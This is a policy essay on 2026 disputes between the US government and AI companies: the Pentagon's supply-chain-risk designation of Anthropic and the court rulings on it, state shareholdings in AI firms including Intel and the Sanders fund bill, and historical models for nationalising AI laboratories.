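American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic passed an 18-month security check and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

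In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

Officials became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

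Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

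Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this wider boycott.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman said the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's reported safeguards "safety theater". If Altman described the deal accurately, the Pentagon may have objected less to the two limits themselves than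 to letting Anthropic interpret them.

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written the risk assessment behind it, in which he called the company hostile. That same morning he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws with similar wording. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

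| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Annual defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
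| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael said in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company's usage limits had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had become public.

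Lin also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. Hegseth had not given the legally required explanation of why milder measures would fail, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach copies running on Pentagon systems, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque to check the way hardware is checked.

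The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it has "noble intentions". The court added that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. In the incident the government cited most often in the California case, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

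Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each military system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He also accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, nine days before the Commerce Department's export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

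Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that sets a restriction the Pentagon dislikes must give in or risk being labelled a national security threat. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's records also support a narrower reading of the law than the majority's.

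The difference in wording explains how Anthropic can be a supply-chain risk under one law and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years, so Katsas thought it had acted because the company refused a contract term. The refusal was part of the cause, but Michael also cited the company's conduct in the press in his assessment, so Lin's finding is more convincing on this point.

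On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

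### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that may limit what it does in a war. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. An officer facing a missile attack might not have time for the call. Katsas shared this worry, writing that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

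That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model. It also partly supports the restriction on contractors, because a missile-defence system bought from another company might contain Claude. But it doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to ban military suppliers from any dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic says that it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and that the government punished it for speaking publicly and tried to force it to remove safeguards it thought necessary. A developer that fears the same treatment may agree to a use its model is not reliable enough for, or keep its doubts to itself. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions discourage open debate among the people who know the technology best.

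The appeals court's reading could also apply far beyond AI safeguards. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Officials might call it a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" the government access. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, raises the concern that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to coerce suppliers.

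### What the blacklisting cost and what it gained

Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. One business partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. Government employees and contractors could then keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, which still bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

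The loss in sales is hard to measure because the figures come from Anthropic. It forecast that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. By October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions. The fate of the $200 million agreement is also unclear. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, carried by AM 920 The Answer, that the Pentagon had cancelled it, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

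The appeals court doubted that the label had badly hurt Anthropic's reputation, because the company's reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion. Investors evidently expected its other business to outweigh the lost government work, though the company might have been worth more without the dispute.

The blacklisting also affects contractors, many of whom have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products in federal work. A firm whose accounting software runs on Claude may not know whether that counts as use in federal work, so some firms may remove Claude everywhere to be safe. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude risk legal trouble and disruption unless Anthropic wins its challenge.

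The main change to other developers' contract terms came from Hegseth's January order, which applies to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. The blacklisting showed them how they could be punished for refusing. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the company's concerns, so the Pentagon could probably have obtained the terms it wanted without punishing anyone.

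The designation did not get the government a safer or more capable model. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove a product that Hegseth admired. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos.

The government can use exclusion to control the terms on which companies sell to it, but this works only on companies that want its business. Exclusion would be a poor response to a model that really was dangerous, because banks, hospitals and foreign customers could keep using it. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to remove safeguards. Purchasing rules could do more for safety if they required safeguards, as the Stop Rogue AI Act would for the agents that federal agencies and their contractors use.

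## State shareholdings in AI companies

A government can also influence an AI company by owning part of it. The United States became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and in 2026 its officials discussed taking stakes in AI laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company.

### What shares let a government decide

Shareholders normally receive a portion of any dividends and vote on who sits on the board, which appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. A contract can add rights to a share or remove them. In 2025 the Trump administration demanded a "golden share" in US Steel before it would allow a Japanese company to buy the firm. Fortune (2025) reports that the share gave the government a veto over company decisions, and that the administration also demanded the right to name a board member.

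Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, pays $10 billion a year in dividends and plans to release a model that its safety staff want to test for longer.

| | 10%, no board seats | 1%, with a veto over releases | 50%, with votes and half the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $100 billion | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Yearly dividend | $1 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Does the government hear of the plan in advance? | Only if the company chooses to tell it | Yes, because the company needs its consent | Yes, through its directors |
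| Can it stop the release? | No | Yes | Yes, if the board votes on it, because a tie blocks the plan |
| Can it order more tests? | No | Only by refusing consent until the company runs them | Yes, with one more director's vote |
| Can it replace the chief executive? | No | No | Yes, with one more director's vote |

The 10% stake earns ten times as much as the 1% stake but gives the government no say over the model.

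### The Intel stake

The US government agreed to take 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. According to Intel, the government had already awarded it all of this money. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government.

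The US government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. It must usually vote as the board recommends, but *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) notes exceptions, such as votes that could harm Intel's relationship with Washington. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The option gives Intel a reason to keep the foundry.

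The US government's stake in Intel was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from a peak of $61.7 billion in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Those figures include shares that Intel has yet to hand over. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel set aside about 159 million of the shares, to release as it receives the Secure Enclave payments, and had released about 24 million of them by late September. The government then held roughly 299 million shares, which would have been worth about $18.7 billion at the December price.

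Court documents show how officials got the deal. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. He dropped the demand after meeting Tan. A week later a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). The lawyer said the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences. A shareholder who is suing the board calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

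The United States gave up conditions on its grants to Intel in return for the shares, although Trump boasted that it paid nothing for them. The CHIPS Act grants had depended on milestones, such as finishing a factory or reaching a production target, and the agreement dropped them for the $5.7 billion. It also cancelled the government's right to reclaim some earlier grants or share in the resulting profits. The government may therefore have less control over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had under the grants.

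There is no public sign that the government has used its Intel votes to change a business decision. But it has influenced Nvidia, in which it has no known stake. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, the company said that senior officials' views had reassured its board about national security.

### The talks with AI laboratories

OpenAI itself proposed a government stake. Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. In April 2026 the company published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. By June officials were holding preliminary talks with several companies about giving up shares voluntarily. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters that "pieces" of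 AI companies could go to the public and that his team would "look into" it.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its figure on OpenAI's March valuation. The stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Altman hoped that other companies would join. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* estimates that the stakes would total about $800 billion if Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also gave 5%. That is equivalent to a single payment of roughly $2,300 to each American.

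Executives at Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in a government stake, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, and Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House as of July. Trump's advisers also disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, a government investment scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

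Trump said "I might" when TIME asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Neither the government nor any of the laboratories had announced an agreement by early December 2026. A deal would need a different legal basis from Intel's, because the laboratories have no comparable unpaid grants to exchange for shares. A Cato Institute policy analyst quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* points out that a president cannot create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

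### Sanders's plan to take half

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That would include Nvidia as well as OpenAI. A company with other businesses, such as Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the government would take shares only in the AI part.

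The company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the government. An investor with 10 of the original shares would go from owning 10% of the company to owning 5%. If the company later gave its employees 10 new shares, it would have to issue another 10 to the government. The rule would apply to each class of share separately, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

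A commission of seven people would vote the shares. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The commission would put as many directors on each board as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced the company's profits.

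With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution. If every shareholder voted, it would need at least one other vote to pass one, but many small shareholders never vote, so it would usually win.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, less its running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that this would start at more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but it is unclear where the cash would come from. The leading laboratories are spending heavily on computing power and are unlikely to pay dividends on that scale soon, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. *What A Tax On AI Can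 Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders adapted, suggests selling some shares regularly or borrowing against them.

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not been enacted by then.

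If the bill did pass, companies would probably challenge it under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes need not be paid in cash, since the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. That case supports payment in kind, but it does little to answer the objection because the shells gave Maryland no control over the oyster companies.

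The companies could also argue that the tax, which Sanders calls an excise, is really a "direct tax". *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* explains that an excise must follow the same rules everywhere, while a direct tax must raise money from each state in proportion to its population. If a court agreed with the companies, California could contribute only about 12% of the total, although many of the leading AI companies are based there.

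### China's 1% shares and India's stake in Sarvam

China's "special management shares" give the state specific powers but little money. In 2020 a company backed by the CAC, China's internet regulator, bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. Weibo told its American investors that the buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content. In 2021 state-backed investors bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and also received one of three board seats.

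It is hard to tell how much control these shares add, because the regulator could already order both companies to remove posts. A director can object before the company publishes anything, which is quicker and less public than an order. The known powers cover content and financing, not whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

India reportedly has a stake in Sarvam AI, a start-up it chose in April 2025 to build a model for Indian languages. The government subsidised the company's use of Nvidia chips, so a shareholding would let taxpayers recover some of the cost if Sarvam succeeds. The stake is meant to help a domestic developer grow, so the state has little reason to slow the company down.

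### A share of the profits and a voice on the board

Supporters of public ownership expect AI to move income from workers to shareholders. A government that owns shares could then pass some of the gains to people who lose their jobs. A tax on profits could do this too, but shares also rise in value before a company makes any profit. Hill and Menke think both Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50% would raise far too little for America's needs, and they want a permanent, self-renewing fund like Norway's.

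Sanders also wants the public to have a say in the companies' decisions, so that commissioners can block harmful ones. Bearer-Friend and Polcz doubt that voluntary deals would achieve this, because they expect companies to offer non-voting shares in private negotiations, possibly in return for weaker regulation.

No existing state shareholding is known to have made an AI developer act more safely. The US government's stake in Intel is a poor test because it is passive and Intel mainly makes chips. Gulf states have invested directly in AI laboratories. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) lists Abu Dhabi's MGX among OpenAI's investors, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI. Neither investor has publicly claimed any influence over safety testing. In June 2026, the US government obtained early access to Anthropic's future models without owning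 a share, by threatening to keep two current models offline.

A 50% stake with board seats would give a state much stronger control, but no state has taken one in a frontier developer. The government's directors could learn about dangerous models while the company was using them only internally, when a licence for public release would not apply. But the Sanders bill might prevent the commission from slowing every company at once, because it forbids votes that coordinate the conduct of competitors. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the government's directors have the same goals. If the ban were enforced, the commission might have to let one company release a risky model because a rival was about to do so.

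### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns shares in a company can lose money by regulating it strictly. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion on paper, and one with 50% would lose more than $60 billion. The 25% payment on chip sales to China creates a similar conflict. Even an offer of shares can raise concerns. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing its stake while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Nobody has shown that the offer affected the decision, but a rival that had made no such offer would have reason to worry about being treated less favourably.

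The Sanders bill reduces this conflict by giving the shares to a separate commission, whose members may not own stock in AI companies. But Congress would still both write the safety laws and spend the fund's income.

Ownership could also give politicians influence over what models tell their users. China took shares in Weibo and ByteDance partly to gain this kind of influence. The magazine *Reason* asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. The bill aims to prevent this by limiting the removal of commissioners, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from removal. Government ownership might also make foreign customers wary. Intel, which earns more than 70% of its revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a major shareholder could expose it to closer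 scrutiny abroad, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

Finally, investors may expect the government to rescue a company it partly owns. When the Intel deal was signed, Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump* predicted that Trump would probably have to find more ways to support the company, because he would not want it to fail during his presidency. A developer that expects a rescue can take bigger risks. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still do so with other money. It would face more pressure if every household received a yearly payment that depended on the companies' share prices.

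## Taking over AI companies

No government had taken ownership or full control of a leading AI laboratory by early December 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the June order against Fable 5, finds the United States "not close to formal nationalization". It also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. Without an AI takeover to study, the best evidence is the law, the likely price and past government takeovers in other industries.

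### Five ways to take control

| Form | How the state gains control | What the owners get | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buys most or all of the shares from willing sellers | The agreed price | Britain bought 51% of Anglo-Persian Oil in 1914 |
| Seizure with compensation | Passes a law that transfers the shares or assets | A price set by law or by a court | France took over its electricity companies in 1946 |
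| Temporary control | Directs the company without owning it | Guaranteed income or rent | US railways, 1917–1920 |
| Monopoly by law | Forbids anyone else to do the work | Payment for any property taken | US atomic energy from 1946 |
| State-led merger | Presses or pays rivals to combine | Shares, contracts or cash | Congress combined bankrupt railways into Conrail in 1976 |

Buying one AI company would leave its competitors in business, so it would not stop another laboratory from releasing a dangerous model. A monopoly or a merger of all the leading laboratories would prevent that, at least within one country. France combined its electricity companies for a different reason, which was that the industry was fragmented. According to Euronews (2026), about 200 private firms generated electricity and 1,150 distributed it before the state took over. A few companies already control frontier AI,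 so a merger would be easier to organise, but it would also remove most of the remaining competition.

### What American law allows

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labour disputes and had decided against it.

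Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes.

No current US law clearly lets a president seize an AI company. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953. A section of the 1948 military draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for military goods. But Congress must have authorised the purchase of those goods exclusively for the armed forces, and a model that millions of civilians use is unlikely to meet that condition.

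A president might try anyway and wait for the courts to rule. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before he had to give them back. Officials could copy an AI company's model weights in far less time. A court could order them to return the company and delete the copies, but it would struggle to check that they had deleted every one.

Congress has much more freedom. It could pay for a purchase, transfer a company to government ownership, take temporary control of laboratories during a war or let only the government train frontier models. A merger of the leading laboratories would probably also need an antitrust exemption.

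The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts usually set this at market value. The government must also pay when it takes control only temporarily. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that compensation had to cover the loss of the laundry's customers. An AI company could make the same claim if its business customers moved to a competitor.

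Banning private companies from training frontier models might cost the government less than taking them over, because it would not acquire anything. The companies would argue that destroying the value of their business amounts to taking it. Courts often reject this argument when a rule protects the public and leaves the owner with other uses for its property, so the outcome is hard to predict.

### The price of one laboratory

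On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list its shares, which closed that day at about $97. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values the company at that price at $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including employees' options and unissued shares. The higher figure is the better guide to the cost of a takeover, because the state would have to settle with the employees if it wanted them to stay.

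In a voluntary sale, shareholders would probably expect more than the market price. A 30% premium would bring the total to about $2.3 trillion.

Borrowing $1.8 trillion at 4% would cost the government $72 billion a year in interest. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. At that rate, the company would take in $68 billion a year, which is less than the interest, and the government would also have to pay for computing power.

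The state would also inherit nearly $900 billion of commitments to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and other partners, a figure from The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It would have to honour these contracts or negotiate a way out of them, but the sum can't simply be added to the price, because the state would get the computing power in return.

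The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American output in their most expensive year, or roughly $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Buying Anthropic would cost 18 times that. Buying OpenAI as well would raise the total to about $3 trillion. The government would still not have Google DeepMind, which it would have to separate from the rest of Google.

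The price of taking over an AI company would be lower after a market crash. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for a takeover in that case, so that the models could serve democratic values instead of profits. Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far. A government could also push the price down by blacklisting a company or restricting its models, as Washington did to Anthropic in 2026. The owners would then ask a court to value the company as if the government had not intervened.

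### What the state would get, and what could leave

The government would be buying the model weights, the training software, the records of past experiments and the contracts with customers. It would get few chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Some of the rental contracts might let the cloud companies withdraw if the laboratory was sold.

The weights a government seized would soon be out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. To stay at the frontier, the government would need the people who could train the next model, and it can't force them to stay because the US Constitution forbids involuntary servitude. California law also voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor, though they couldn't lawfully take secret methods with them.

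Compensating shareholders could make employees more likely to resign. Anthropic's share sale made thousands of employees millionaires, at least on paper, and a government purchase would turn their shares into cash. To retain staff, the state could offer new bonuses and keep the laboratory outside the civil service pay scales. That might not persuade people to stay if they object to military work or distrust the government of the day.

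Data centres abroad would be another weak point. Under an American law, officials could put a new manager in charge of the company's headquarters, but they could not command the police in countries where the company keeps servers. If relations broke down, a host government might seize servers holding copies of the weights. Officials would need to remove or delete those copies before announcing the takeover.

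### Railways and telephones in the First World War

The United States has taken over whole industries before. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways, which were badly congested with war traffic. Unlike Truman, he acted under a law, passed in 1916, that let the president take over transport in wartime. The government ran the railways as a single system, sharing tracks and stations between companies that had been competitors. It guaranteed the owners their average income from the three years before the takeover.

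The government raised wages and rates, lost roughly $1 billion and returned the railways in March 1920. Congestion eased, though economists still disagree about how much government control contributed.

President Wilson took over the US telephone and telegraph networks in August 1918, after Congress passed a resolution allowing it. The postmaster general left the companies' managers in place and approved higher charges. The government returned the networks to their owners a year later.

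In both cases the state mainly had to run existing equipment, with staff who had few other places to do the same job. The Post Office did not need to invent a better telephone quickly. The precedents therefore show that Congress can arrange a temporary takeover and end it, but they offer little evidence on whether a laboratory would keep improving its models under state control.

### The atomic monopoly

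Nuclear technology is a better comparison for research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of nearly all fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own reactors. But outside organisations still did much of the commission's work. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

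Other countries soon had the bomb despite the monopoly. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. The 1946 Act cut off Britain, which had contributed to the wartime project, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

In 1954 Congress partly opened the nuclear industry to companies, allowing them to build and own reactors under licence while keeping weapons a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and concern about this conflict led Congress to split the agency in 1974. A government agency that both built frontier models and judged their safety would have the same conflict.

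A government monopoly on AI would be harder to establish than the US nuclear monopoly of 1946. The US government already owned the bomb factories then, so it did not have to buy them. It could also control uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce. A government today could restrict large clusters of chips in a similar way, but not the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

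### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked an emergency law that no minister had used since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Officials accused the chief executive of improperly moving money, technology and other assets abroad.

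Members of Nexperia's own board went to a business court in Amsterdam, which suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the shares with a trustee. The Dutch state did not take ownership. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says that the court acted independently.

China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which handled about 70% of the company's assembly work. Honda cut production at its Ontario plant by half, according to Caixin Global (2025), and European carmakers warned in late October that they might have to stop production within days. China let the exports resume after a trade deal with Washington and talks with the Dutch. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

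The court's measures stayed in force, and the company split in two. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that the Chinese subsidiaries stopped following orders from headquarters in October 2025 and that Nexperia says it no longer controls them. A court in Dongguan, China, has frozen Nexperia's shares in them until August 2029. Wingtech also suffered, with sales in the first half of 2026 down more than 90% from a year earlier.

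On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court allowed the officials it had appointed to look for new investors. It also ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with fines of up to €300 million if it does, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech calls the officials' plans "expropriation", intends to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

The Dutch government kept control of Nexperia's headquarters but not of its factories in China, and car workers in Canada were among those harmed. An American takeover of an AI laboratory would face less of this risk if the laboratory's main data centres were in the United States. But a foreign government that seized a single server holding the weights could run the whole model, whereas Nexperia's assembly plants still needed wafers from elsewhere.

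### Who wants a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will run some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks imply pressure from officials. The researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for huge amounts of chips and power.

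Aschenbrenner doesn't insist on state ownership. He thinks the laboratories might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk reports that this was its top recommendation. The commission was not asking the government to take over AI companies, and one of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with them.

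Soon after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in early 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. According to SoylentNews, he called instead for a close partnership between governments and AI companies. A colleague of his was asked whether OpenAI's contracts would force it to hand AGI over to the Pentagon, and she said no.

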